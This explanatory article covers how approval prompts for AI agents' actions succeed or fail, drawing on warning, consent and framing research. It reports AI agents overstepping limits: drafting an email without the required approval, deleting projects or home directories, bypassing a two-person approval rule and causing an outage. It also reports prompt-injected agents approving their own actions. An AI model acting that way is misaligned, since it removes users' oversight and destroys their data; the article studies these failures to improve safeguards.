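# Omission, framing and salience in human approval prompts for automated actions

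## What an approval prompt asks a person to decide

An approval prompt is a message describing an action that software will take only if a person allows it. Phones show one when an app requests access to the camera, and operating systems show one when an installer requests administrator rights. AI agents now produce many of them. In an agent, a language model picks actions, such as editing a file or sending an email, and a surrounding program called the harness carries them out. Because the model sometimes picks a bad action, the harness often requests approval before acting.

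The approver is the person, or in some products a second model, that answers the approval prompt. An approver ought to refuse harmful proposals, meaning actions that would cause damage or breach what the user asked for or forbade, and let the rest through. Whether the approver does so depends partly on the approver and partly on which facts the prompt contains, how they are worded, what comes first and who wrote it. It also depends on how many similar prompts the approver has already answered that day. Researchers studied these influences in security warnings, consent dialogs and medical consent long before agents existed, and since 2025 they have begun to study them in people who supervise agents.

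### The parts of a prompt

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a short approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file called foo, one folder above the working folder. Codex showed the question "Would you like to run the following command?" and a one-line shell script. The script checks that the file exists, stops with an error if it doesn't, makes the replacement with a text-editing program called sed, and then searches the file for both words. One of the possible answers was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i".

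The file's location probably triggered this prompt. OpenAI documents a setting under which Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, and asks when it needs to go beyond it. The prompt describes the action only by showing the script, and the effect, one changed word in one file, doesn't appear on the screen.

Approval prompts also differ in where the description comes from. Here the model generated the script and the harness copied it to the screen. In other designs, the agent explains the action in prose, or separate software computes a description from the exact action that will run. The source matters because some approvers will rely on whatever the agent wrote. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) includes a simulated approver that decides from the agent's own text whenever the prompt contains any.

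The "Don't ask again" button combines two decisions. A person who picks it allows one edit to one file and also, it seems, later edits with the same command to files that nobody has mentioned yet. The last part of the prompt is its timing. Codex shows the prompt before the script runs, in the middle of a task, while the user is waiting or has turned to something else. Zhong and colleagues instead built a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes in a holding area, so that the user can review most of them at the end, when their effects are visible.

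*Approve What, Exactly?* tells the language models that stand in for the approver to "Approve only if the action is what the user asked for." They must deny an action that goes beyond the request or could harm the user. So the approver has to compare the action with the request and also judge its consequences. The models receive the user's exact request alongside the proposed action. The Codex prompt shows a person the action without the request, so they have to remember the request or scroll up to find it.

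### When agents ask

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They started each agent in a clean environment, gave it access to a test Gmail account or a local folder if it supported this, and set it tasks within those limits. They repeated the tasks under every available setting, then withdrew the permission and tried again.

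| Agent | When it asked | What the user could not control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | According to a setting for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Under "Needs approval", a model sometimes approved actions without telling the user |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Before every action that a permission policy covered | No way to grant approval in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode (remote browser) | Never | No permission settings at all; it opened Gmail freely |
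| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Before deleting files in the user's folder, for example | No way to revoke a permission inside the app |
| Codex (desktop) | By default, put decisions to the user | The optional model reviewer covers every tool in the session or none |

The first row is unusual because Claude created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's log recorded the call as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their instructions. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. The harm is slight because the email was not sent, but someone who has chosen that setting will reasonably take the absence of a prompt to mean that nothing has happened. Claude Cowork has a related problem in the wording of its deletion prompt. The prompt's warning suggests that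 the permission ends when a new task begins, but Michael and Roesner found that the old task keeps the permission and can use it again if the user reopens it. These products change quickly, and the table describes them as of mid-2026.

Coding agents let users choose more directly what triggers a prompt. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that change files, run shell commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In Auto mode, a second model reviews those actions instead. Codex users can choose to be prompted for every command outside a trusted set, only when an action would go outside the sandbox, or never. They can also send eligible prompts to a reviewer agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, that agent receives a compact transcript of the session and the exact request.

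Those triggers depend on the type of command or its reach. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, instead uses the action's consequences (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). The developer tags each kind of action as always irreversible (uploading a file), maybe irreversible (clicking a button) or never irreversible (scrolling). "Always" actions bring up a prompt, and "never" actions run without one. For "maybe" actions, a language model checks whether the action could affect the user's safety or security, would be hard to undo, touches data, privacy or important system state, or affects other people. Any one of these is enough to bring up a prompt, and the model is instructed to request approval when unsure.

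None of those four questions is about whether the user wanted the action (though one of the judge's worked examples, code that creates files the user did not approve, comes close). The rule picks out consequential actions, which may be exactly what the user ordered. When 12 people tried Magentic-UI in hour-long sessions, six thought it needless to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while four said payment deserved a prompt. Four wanted a third answer besides approve and disapprove. The sample is tiny, but the wish for a third answer fits a recommendation in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. The paper recommends that permission systems let people reject one action without rejecting the whole approach, or reject the approach without rejecting the action.

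Mozannar and colleagues also tested Magentic-UI against 24 attacks, such as web pages with planted instructions to leak secret keys, and none worked under the default settings. This is good evidence for the layered design but weak evidence about approvers, because in many scenarios the agent paused for approval and the researchers counted that as a success. In several others, the sandbox kept the sensitive file out of reach even if someone approved. With the protections switched off, planted instructions could get the agent to log into its own web interface and approve its own actions.

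### A shared drive with 37 contracts on it

In a hypothetical example, a user tells an agent to delete the old files from a shared drive but keep the contracts. The agent proposes to delete the entire `archive` folder, which holds 4,212 files, including 37 contracts, and has no backup. The barest prompt shows only two buttons, Allow and Refuse, and the command `rm -r /shared/archive`, which deletes the folder and everything in it.

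The right answer is Refuse, because the action would breach an explicit instruction and nobody could reverse it. The user does want the other 4,175 files gone, which are about 99% of the total. One can change a single feature of this prompt, for example by adding the file count or swapping the buttons, without changing the facts.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of the confirmed incidents and demonstrated exploits, 39% involved deletion. Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, full recovery was impossible in 40% of cases, and more than half of those were total losses, such as the loss of personal data without backups. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

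### From the screen to the decision

If the user with the shared drive clicks Allow, a standard model from warning research can help locate where the prompt failed. In the version of this communication-human information processing model (C-HIP) in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002), a message travels from a source through a channel to a receiver. It must then get through the receiver's attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation before it changes behaviour. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) divide attention into first switching to the message and then staying with it long enough to extract the information. Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue* (2010) adds that a block at any stage can stop the process, and that surroundings such as poor lighting or other people can cause a block.

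Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), adapted the model to computer security and attached questions to each stage, such as whether users notice the message, understand it, believe it and are able to take the right action. Cranor also added interference, because an attacker may tamper with a security message, which rarely happens with product labels. The framework is more a checklist than a theory of the mind, and Cranor warns against reading it as a strict sequence, since people skip and repeat stages.

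An approval prompt is easy to notice because it halts the work until someone answers, which puts it at the active end of Cranor's scale of security messages from passive to active. Keeping people's attention on it is harder. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% believed that they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% reported approving by default. People probably overstate their care in such answers, and habituation, the weakening of attention to a message seen repeatedly, also makes careful reading less likely. Still, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, so the shared-drive prompt would probably be read more carefully than most.

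Reading the prompt carefully might not help, because a user who knows what `rm -r` does can understand the command and still not know about the 37 contracts. The user's beliefs may also mislead them. They told the agent to keep the contracts and may well assume that it has, and in the same survey, 57.0% were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted. Motivation matters too, because the user has to answer the prompt before the drive can be cleaned, and Cranor expects people who mind delay more than risk to dismiss security messages. Finally, a suspicious user can press Refuse, but they have to leave the prompt and open the folder to find out whether the suspicion is correct, and neither button lets them approve the deletion while keeping the contracts.

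Approval prompts differ from the warnings that Wogalter and colleagues wrote guidelines for. According to those guidelines, an effective warning has a signal word such as DANGER, describes the hazard, explains the consequences and tells people how to avoid them. The writer of a warning knows that a hazard exists, but the designer of an approval prompt usually doesn't know whether there will be one, since the same template has to serve for harmless and harmful proposals. In Cranor's terms, the prompt's content is closer to a notice, which gives people the facts they need to judge for themselves, though the prompt interrupts them as forcefully as a warning. Cranor advises leaving people out wherever software can make the better decision, and involving them where the decision depends on context that a computer cannot easily capture. What this user meant by "contracts" is arguably context of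 that kind.

### Catch rate and false refusal rate

An approver can go wrong in two ways, so it takes two numbers to describe how well a prompt works:

- catch rate = harmful proposals refused ÷ all harmful proposals
- false refusal rate = harmless proposals refused ÷ all harmless proposals

Some papers report the unsafe approval rate instead, which is one minus the catch rate.

Neither number means much alone. An approver who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate and is useless, and one who approves everything never refuses a harmless action. More generally, anyone who answers without regard to the content, by coin toss for instance, will on average have the same value for both rates. The gap between the two is the sign that people are telling harmful from harmless. (Signal detection theory treats this more carefully, by separating sensitivity, how well people tell the two apart, from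 criterion, how ready they are to refuse.)

The overall approval rate is an even poorer guide. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, but an approver could reach that rate while catching every harmful proposal or none. In an invented example with 200 prompts, 10 of them harmful, an approver who allows 93% refuses 14. If those 14 include all 10 harmful proposals, the catch rate is 100% and the false refusal rate is about 2%. If they include none, the catch rate is zero and the false refusal rate is about 7%.

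The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. A wrongly approved deletion loses 37 contracts for good, while a wrongly refused one delays the user by perhaps a minute. The catch rate and the rate of wrong refusals both matter, though, because people switch off a safeguard they find too obstructive. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user of Cursor, another coding agent, disabled its delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

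In a harmless version of the shared drive example, a colleague has already moved the 37 contracts elsewhere. The agent proposes the same command for the same folder, so the bare prompt is identical. Unless approvers look in the folder or already know what is in it, they will refuse equally often in both cases, and the catch rate will equal the false refusal rate however carefully they read. A red signal word might raise both rates together. The prompt can separate them only if it includes a fact that differs between the two cases, such as the number of contracts in the folder.

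An experiment therefore has to include harmless proposals as well as harmful ones, and two from 2026 do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), each participant's session covered 11 actions that the task required and 7 that overreached. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gave 80 volunteers a mix of unsafe and legitimate requests, and each volunteer made 12 decisions, for a total of 960.

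## What the prompt leaves out

The bare prompt for the shared drive shows only a command and two buttons, with no sign of the 37 contracts. A careful reader could compensate by trusting a thin description less than a full one. Consumer psychologists have tested whether people do this, mostly with descriptions of cameras, bicycles and cars, and people generally don't. They fail to notice that relevant facts are missing and judge as if the facts they have were enough, a tendency called omission neglect.

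### How a description sets its own criteria

In an early study, *The role of prior knowledge and missing information in multiattribute evaluation* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr, 1992), people who knew little or a moderate amount about cameras rated a camera about as highly and confidently after reading a few good things about it as after reading many. They gave more moderate ratings only when something made them aware that important information was missing.

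In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (2003), Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues gave 171 students four comments about a touring bicycle. Some students read about its cornering, comfort, frame and paint, and the others read about its components, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds the researchers took the comments away and asked which features matter most when judging a bicycle. On average, students named 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four that the other group had read about. The students had apparently used the comments to decide what to look for in a bicycle, as well as to learn what this one was like. Whether the comments were favourable made no clear difference.

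Another of their experiments shows that a general reminder of other considerations helps little. Ninety-eight business students read three good points about a car and then divided 100 percentage points among its features according to importance. Some students had a list of nine features and a tenth entry called "all other attributes". The rest had only the three features they had read about and the same catch-all entry. If students with the short list had kept the six missing features in mind, they would have put the weight of those features into the catch-all. Instead they gave the three described features 80.8% of the weight, compared with 34.7% among students with the full list. They also liked the car more, rating it 1.65 on a scale from −4 to +4, against 0.31. A "More details" link on an approval prompt resembles that catch-all entry, and may do as little to make people consider what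 the prompt omits.

The full list, expertise and comparison each reduced the bias in these experiments. The 18 students who did best on a test of bicycle knowledge named features from both sets about equally often, although 18 people is a small group. In the shared-drive case, the relevant expertise is knowing what is in the folder, which someone who has used the command line for twenty years may not have. When 83 students rated a car described by three good points, they gave it 1.29 if they saw it alone and 0.66 if they also saw a second car described by six other points. An approval prompt normally shows only one proposal, so the reader doesn't get the benefit of comparison.

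The timing of an approval prompt may help people notice what it leaves out. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* found that people detect omissions more readily when they judge something near at hand or think about it concretely, and an approver is deciding about a specific action that will run at once. But knowledge that people picked up earlier doesn't last. In *The benefits of deciding now and not later*, Hernandez, Costa Filho and colleagues (2023) asked students to rate the importance of six features of cable TV plans, then either choose between plans described by four other features or postpone the choice and collect more information. When the choice came straight after the ratings, 52.4% of students postponed it, compared with 33.3% when it came a week later.

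In a second experiment, with air conditioners, students who had read a buying guide a week earlier were no better at noticing missing features than students who had never seen it, but they felt more confident. About half of the people assigned to wait a week never came back, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is evidence against relying on a tutorial during an agent's installation to teach users what to check.

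### Marking the gap

Sometimes a fact is missing because somebody would rather not show it. Sah and Read (2020), in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, gave 1,104 online participants a doctor's profile and asked how likely they were to choose that doctor. Local doctors had trustworthiness ratings between 51 and 99. Some participants saw this doctor's rating, while for others it was withheld in different ways. The researchers used the answers of those who saw it to work out which rating would have made the doctor as popular as each way of withholding it did.

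| How the profile treated the missing rating | Disclosed rating with the same effect |
|---|---|
| No row for trustworthiness at all | 87 |
| A labelled row with an empty space | 83 |
| "Doctor did not provide" | 77 |
| "Doctor refused to provide" | 64 |

So a doctor with a terrible rating did better by refusing to disclose it than by publishing it. Asking participants to estimate the missing rating before they decided made them no less likely to choose the doctor. This was surprising because Kardes, Posavac and colleagues (2006), in *Debiasing omission neglect*, had found that a similar exercise made people's judgments more moderate. In another of Sah and Read's experiments, 117 students could move back and forth between four doctors' profiles. Being able to compare profiles did not by itself make them suspicious of information that was missing without explanation. But when the missing information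 was marked "declined to disclose", they treated the doctor about as harshly as students who saw the bad information itself.

These participants were choosing products and doctors in imaginary situations, with no task waiting, so the effects are probably different in size for approval prompts, but plausibly go in the same direction. If a harness can't find out whether a backup exists, a line reading "Backup: not checked" should make people warier than an empty space, which is hardly better than no line. Even so, participants treated "refused" far more leniently than the true facts might have deserved. When software can obtain the missing fact, it is safer to show it than to say it is missing.

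### What a doctor has to disclose

No prompt can show everything, so someone has to decide which facts an approver should be given. The same question has been debated in medicine for decades, because a patient's consent means little if the doctor left out something important. Courts have used two main standards. The professional standard requires a doctor to disclose what other competent doctors would, while the reasonable-patient standard requires disclosure of what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know before deciding.

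The leading American case for the reasonable-patient standard is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury, aged 19, became paralysed after a back operation, and the surgeon had not mentioned a risk of paralysis that he put at about 1%. The federal appeals court in Washington held that doctors must disclose any material risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant when deciding. The court also expected doctors to explain the alternatives and what would probably happen without treatment. They could leave out dangers that were common knowledge or that the patient already knew about. American states remain divided between the two standards.

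The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this because serious harm to the baby was very unlikely and because she thought women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby was deprived of oxygen during the birth and has cerebral palsy. The court held that the doctor should have told her. Under its test, a risk is also material, and must be disclosed, if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would care about it.

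A developer who writes one template for all deletions is roughly following a professional standard, since the template shows what developers normally show. The reasonable-patient standard would start from what the user would want to know, and most people who share a drive would want to know that a deletion is permanent. The second part of the *Montgomery* test applies even more directly, because the harness has a record of this user telling the agent to keep the contracts, so there is little doubt that the 37 contracts matter to them.

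The analogy is imperfect because a court decides what was material after the harm has happened, when the undisclosed risk looks obvious, while a designer has to choose the facts in advance for thousands of different actions. A doctor can also talk with the patient and find out what worries them. Designers can learn from the legal tests whose point of view to take, but the tests aren't evidence that people decide better once they have the facts.

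### Does supplying the fact help?

Some of the best evidence that it can comes from drug advertising. American magazine advertisements for prescription drugs used to come with a page of small print called the brief summary, which listed side effects at length and often gave no usable figure for how well the drug worked. The drug facts box replaces that page with a table showing how many people had each outcome with and without the drug. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009), in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*, tested the box in two randomised trials with about 450 American adults. Everyone received advertisements for two drugs, with the usual small print for the control group and the boxes for the other group.

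One trial used two heartburn drugs. One was clearly more effective, and neither had worse side effects. With the boxes, 70% of people recognised that one drug was a lot more effective, against 8% with the small print. If both drugs were free, 68% of people with the boxes said they would take the better one, against 31% with the small print. The other trial included a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Of the people with the box, 72% correctly stated how much the statin reduced the risk, compared with 9% of the control group. Most of the control group overestimated the benefit, and 65% overestimated it by a factor of ten or more.

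The heartburn result is the useful one here because it shows whether people chose correctly. The box moved people towards the better option, whereas a frightening warning might have put them off both drugs, much as a red signal word might raise both the catch rate and the false refusal rate. But the participants were reading at leisure and making a hypothetical choice between two products, with all the numbers available from clinical trials. A person approving an agent's action has less time, and often nobody has worked out the numbers yet.

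### Permissions that list resources

Software permission screens have usually given people far less information. In 2011, an Android phone showed a list of permissions before installing each app, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In the lab, the researchers could classify the attention of 24 people. Of these, 4 (17%) looked at the permissions, and 10 did not know that the screen listed any. In the survey, 17.5% reported looking at permissions the last time they installed an app.

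People also had trouble understanding the permissions. Each survey respondent saw three permissions and had to choose what each one allowed. Eight of 302 (2.6%) got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, though about half of all answers included at least one correct choice. Many mistakes came from the large category headings. When a permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card, while 35% correctly chose phone calls.

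Felt and colleagues also asked the lab participants whether an app they used could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Most of these apps had no such permission, so participants had to infer the answer from the permission's absence from the list. That requires knowing what else could have been listed, and Android then had 134 permissions. One participant with some Android programming experience got it wrong because he didn't know whether texting had its own permission. This problem is closely related to omission neglect, except that participants noticed the list didn't mention texting but couldn't tell what that meant.

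The paper recommends that warnings describe risks instead of resources, so that "full Internet access" might become "use your data plan". It also recommends cutting the number of permissions until people can remember them all, and hiding those with no clear risk. Felt and colleagues did not test these changes. Android has since delayed many requests until an app first needs the resource, so the 17% figure describes an old design. Prompts from coding agents still name a resource without explaining what could happen to it.

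### Commands without their effects

A shell command is an even less helpful description than an Android permission, because the same command can do different things on different machines. Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in their 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that the user's review of the agent's actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a report can count under both).

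Some of the uninformative prompts contained long one-line scripts that few people could follow. Short commands can be just as opaque. Approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code that file contains, and the command looks the same whether the code is harmless or not. Zhong and colleagues also describe an agent running `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a Rust program, on a project that depends on a malicious package. The package's build script reads the user's private login key and changes their shell settings, while the prompt shows only a routine build.

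The user can't learn what the prompt leaves out by reading it more closely, and the agent often can't supply the missing information either. In 68% of the cases where the reports made the agent's reaction clear, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. An agent asked to describe the consequences in its own words would therefore sometimes give a confident description that omits the damage.

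The figure of 31 out of 290 doesn't estimate how often prompts mislead people, because people post about disasters and seldom about prompts they answered correctly. An agent also labelled most of the reports, using definitions that the researchers had developed by hand, though they reviewed its output. In a larger group of 80 reports, actions went through automatically, so better wording wouldn't have helped because nobody saw a prompt. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, because repeated prompts that people can't evaluate lead them to allow everything. That is plausible, but public reports can't establish it.

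### Seven kinds of omission

The facts missing from a prompt fall into seven kinds: target, quantity, recipient, reversibility, side effects, alternatives and uncertainty. The table applies each to the command `rm -r /shared/archive`, with a few invented details. The last column covers the harmless version, in which a colleague has already moved the contracts.

| Kind | What the bare prompt omits | In the harmless version |
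|---|---|---|
| Target | The folder contains contracts, which the user said to keep | It contains none |
| Quantity | The command deletes 4,212 files | 4,175 files |
| Recipient | Twelve colleagues share the drive and will lose the files too | The same |
| Reversibility | No backup exists | The same |
| Side effects | A monthly report reads its figures from a spreadsheet in the folder | The same |
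| Alternatives | The agent could delete the other 4,175 files and leave the 37 contracts | Deleting the whole folder already does this |
| Uncertainty | The agent judged the files by their names and opened none of them | The same, unless somebody has checked |

A path alone may not show the user what a command will affect. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde, which the shell reads as the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory instead. A prompt that showed the resolved location and some of its contents would have exposed the mistake to almost anyone. Of the confirmed incidents and demonstrated exploits in those reports, 42% involved harm outside the project folder, so a user who assumes that the agent is working only inside that folder will often be wrong.

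Stating a quantity helps when it clashes with what the user expects. Somebody who thinks the archive contains a few dozen files will stop when they see 4,212. In this example the user may well expect thousands, in which case they learn nothing from the difference between 4,212 and 4,175.

A deletion sends data to no one, but it can still affect other people. Leaving out the recipient is worse when data leaves the machine. If the agent first copied the archive to an online storage service, the approver would need to know who could open the copy. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the incidents and exploits in the file reports. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 documented incidents involving AI agents and found that, when agents worked with more autonomy, some of the harm reached people who had never used the agent.

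One of their cases involves side effects. A coding agent at Amazon had the job of repairing a bug, but it was running with the high-level permissions of an engineer. It got around a rule that two people must approve any change to live systems, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. A prompt that mentioned only the bug fix would have been accurate but incomplete. Side effects are also the hardest omission to repair, since software may have to run a command to find out everything it does. This is one reason Zhong and colleagues built the holding area. The holding area can't help once an agent has read a secret, so their system issues a separate prompt when something tries to open a sensitive file.

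Reversibility is the same in both versions of the example, so it can't help the approver distinguish them. It is still worth showing because it helps the approver judge how carefully to check. If the files can't be recovered, a minute spent looking in the folder before answering is a small effort compared with losing them. If they would go to a recycle bin, the user can reasonably click Allow and check later. The approver still needs to know the target to decide whether to allow the action.

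Alternatives are easy to forget because the two buttons imply that there are no other choices. In *Canterbury*, the court expected doctors to mention other treatments, and a patient who hears about a safer one may refuse the proposed treatment without refusing treatment altogether. Likewise, a user who learns that the agent could spare the 37 contracts has a reason to refuse this command and can request that alternative instead.

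Finally, a prompt may present a guess as a fact. If the harness counts contracts by searching file names for the word "contract", it will miss a signed agreement saved as `scan_0193.pdf`. The line "37 contracts" then looks like a full count when it is only a minimum. A count of zero would be worse, because it would reassure the user about files that nobody has opened.

### Too many facts

One objection to adding seven lines to a prompt is that users will read it less. Some users already face hundreds of prompts in a session, according to Zhong and colleagues, and thousands of extra lines would probably lead more of them to choose the setting that allows everything.

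Medical consent forms show that adding detail can reduce understanding. Epstein and Lasagna (1969), in *Obtaining Informed Consent*, gave volunteers consent forms of different lengths for a study of a drug that was actually aspirin, identified by its chemical name. The longer the form, the less the volunteers understood. Forms have still grown over the decades, partly because listing each additional risk protects the institution from a complaint that it failed to disclose it. The judges in *Montgomery* wrote that a doctor does not fulfil the duty to inform by overwhelming the patient with technical detail or by collecting a signature.

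Cutting words isn't enough by itself, though. *A Randomized Trial Comparing Concise and Standard Consent Forms in the START Trial* (Grady et al., 2017) compared a standard consent form with a much shorter one among more than 4,000 people joining a study of HIV treatment. Both groups understood the study about equally well. This is a good reason to use the shorter form, since it saves everyone time, but it suggests that length is only part of the problem. The drug facts box did better because it changed the content, replacing a page of small print with the few numbers on which the choice depended.

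An approval prompt could follow the same rule. The harness would work out many facts and show only the few that could change this user's answer to this request. For the shared drive, "Deletes 37 contracts you asked to keep. No backup." gives the two most important facts in nine words. The harness could leave out the number of colleagues and the monthly report, or put them one click away. It could also skip the prompt for an action that is harmless and easy to undo. Felt and colleagues wanted to hide low-risk permissions for much the same reason.

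However, choosing which facts to show brings back omission neglect. If the description sets the criteria, a prompt about contracts will make people think about contracts. Suppose the folder also contains the only copies of some tax records, which the user forgot to mention. The agent corrects the command to spare the contracts, the new prompt shows "Contracts deleted: 0", and the user approves it more confidently than they would have approved the bare command. Sah and Read's results suggest that adding "other files not checked" would help somewhat, but probably not much, judging by the students who gave "all other attributes" less than a fifth of the weight. Moving the files to a recycle bin for 30 days would protect the tax records even if nobody thought of them.

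## How wording and stated reasons change the answer

Two prompts can contain the same facts and still get different answers. Framing is the choice between equivalent descriptions of the same facts. For example, a 90% chance of surviving an operation is the same as a 10% chance of dying from it, but people often respond as though the two described different operations.

### Three kinds of framing

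By the 1990s, researchers had published many framing experiments, and some seemed to contradict each other. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued that much of the confusion came from treating different effects as one, and they separated three types of framing.

Risky-choice framing affects choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. In the best-known example, by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Other people read that 400 would die under the certain programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

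Attribute framing describes a feature of something in a favourable or unfavourable way. People rate ground beef labelled "75% lean" more highly than the same beef labelled "25% fat". Goal framing presents either the benefit of doing something or the disadvantage of not doing it. For example, women might read in a leaflet on breast self-examination that those who do it are more likely to find a tumour early, or that those who don't are less likely to.

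For the shared drive, "99.1% of these files match your rule" is an attribute frame, and "Without this permission, the clean-up can't finish" is a goal frame. Risky choices are less common in approval prompts, but an approver faces one when, for example, refusing will certainly waste an hour's work and allowing the action will probably be fine.

### Survival and mortality figures

The standard medical example is *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and colleagues, 1982). The researchers asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered better odds of living for five years, but about 10 in 100 patients died during or soon after the operation, whereas nobody died during radiation treatment. The researchers presented the figures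 to some participants as chances of living and to others as chances of dying.

All three groups found surgery much more attractive when they read the chances of living than when they read the chances of dying. Tversky, who worked on the study, later reported with Kahneman that 18% of people chose radiation after reading survival figures and 44% after reading mortality figures. The doctors were about as susceptible as the patients, despite their medical knowledge. Participants also chose surgery more often when the researchers named the two treatments than when they left them unnamed, even though the numbers were the same.

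Later work generally supports the existence of framing effects but suggests they are smaller. Kühberger's meta-analysis of 136 papers (1998) found an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to moderate. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, at roughly half its original size. For health messages, a Cochrane review of 35 studies by Akl and colleagues (2011) found that describing an attribute positively or negatively made little or no difference to how persuasive the message was, though much of the evidence was of low quality.

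Some of the classic framing effect may come from omission rather than framing in the strict sense. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, while the gamble's description covers both the good and the bad outcome. A reader might reasonably wonder whether more than 200 could survive. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* examined 81 variants of such problems with samples of 906 and 521 people. The usual pattern can grow, disappear or reverse depending on whether the descriptions include positive information, negative information or both. A designer could therefore reduce the effect by completing the description.

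### Relative risks, percentages and counts

Numbers have frames of their own. Suppose that a company advertises a safety mode that prevents 75% of an agent's accidental deletions. This is a relative reduction, and nobody can tell from it how common the accidents were in the first place. If the agent used to delete something by accident in 4 of every 10,000 commands and now does so in 1 of every 10,000, the conversion is:

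- relative reduction = (4 − 1) ÷ 4 = 75%
- absolute reduction = 4/10,000 − 1/10,000 = 3/10,000, or 0.03 percentage points

The first figure makes the mode sound essential and the second makes it sound pointless. A count over a familiar period is easier to judge. Someone whose agent runs 200 commands a day will reach 10,000 in 50 days, and can expect one accident in that time instead of four. If accidents had fallen from 4 in 10 million commands to 1 in 10 million, the advertised reduction could still be 75%, but the same person would avoid three accidents in about 137 years.

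In a second Cochrane review from 2011, Akl and colleagues found that people perceive a relative reduction as larger than the equivalent absolute one and find it more persuasive. They also found that people understand counts such as "3 in 100" better than percentages.

On the shared drive, the contracts make up 0.88% of the folder, or about 1 file in 114, and the other files make up 99.12%. Three features of the larger percentage make it a poor guide to the harm:

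- It depends on the number of harmless files. If the folder held 42,120 files and the same 37 contracts, the share of matching files would rise to 99.9% and the user would lose just as much.
- It depends on what one divides by. If the whole drive contains 40 contracts, the command deletes 92.5% of them.
- Rounding can hide the problem completely. With whole percentages, a folder of 4,212 files could include up to 21 contracts and the prompt would still read "100% of these files match your rule".

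The count of 37 has none of these faults, but a count can still mislead a reader who can't tell whether it is large. "Deletes 4,175 files" may alarm somebody who doesn't know that an old build folder often holds that many.

### Polite requests and familiar dialogs

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. Polite wording made people less likely to consent, although social psychologists had found that people comply more readily with polite requests. Button labels that presented the decision as voluntary also reduced consent. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it.

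Böhme and Köpsell argue that years of licence agreements had trained people to accept such dialogs without reading them. They measured careful thought by how long people took to answer and whether they opened the online help. The data suggested that politeness had a slight positive effect, but that the stronger effect of automatic acceptance hid it. A polite request probably looked less like the dialogs people were used to clicking through.

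*The Power of Words* (Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel, 2025), a more recent experiment, found something similar on phones. It studied rationales, the short messages in which an app explains why it wants a permission. The researchers split rationales from popular Android apps into parts and recombined them into 320 versions. 960 people from 31 countries each answered four requests, for the camera, location, microphone and storage. "We would like access to your storage" got fewer approvals than the impersonal "Storage permission is needed". The researchers suspect that the polite version made the permission seem optional, though they didn't test this.

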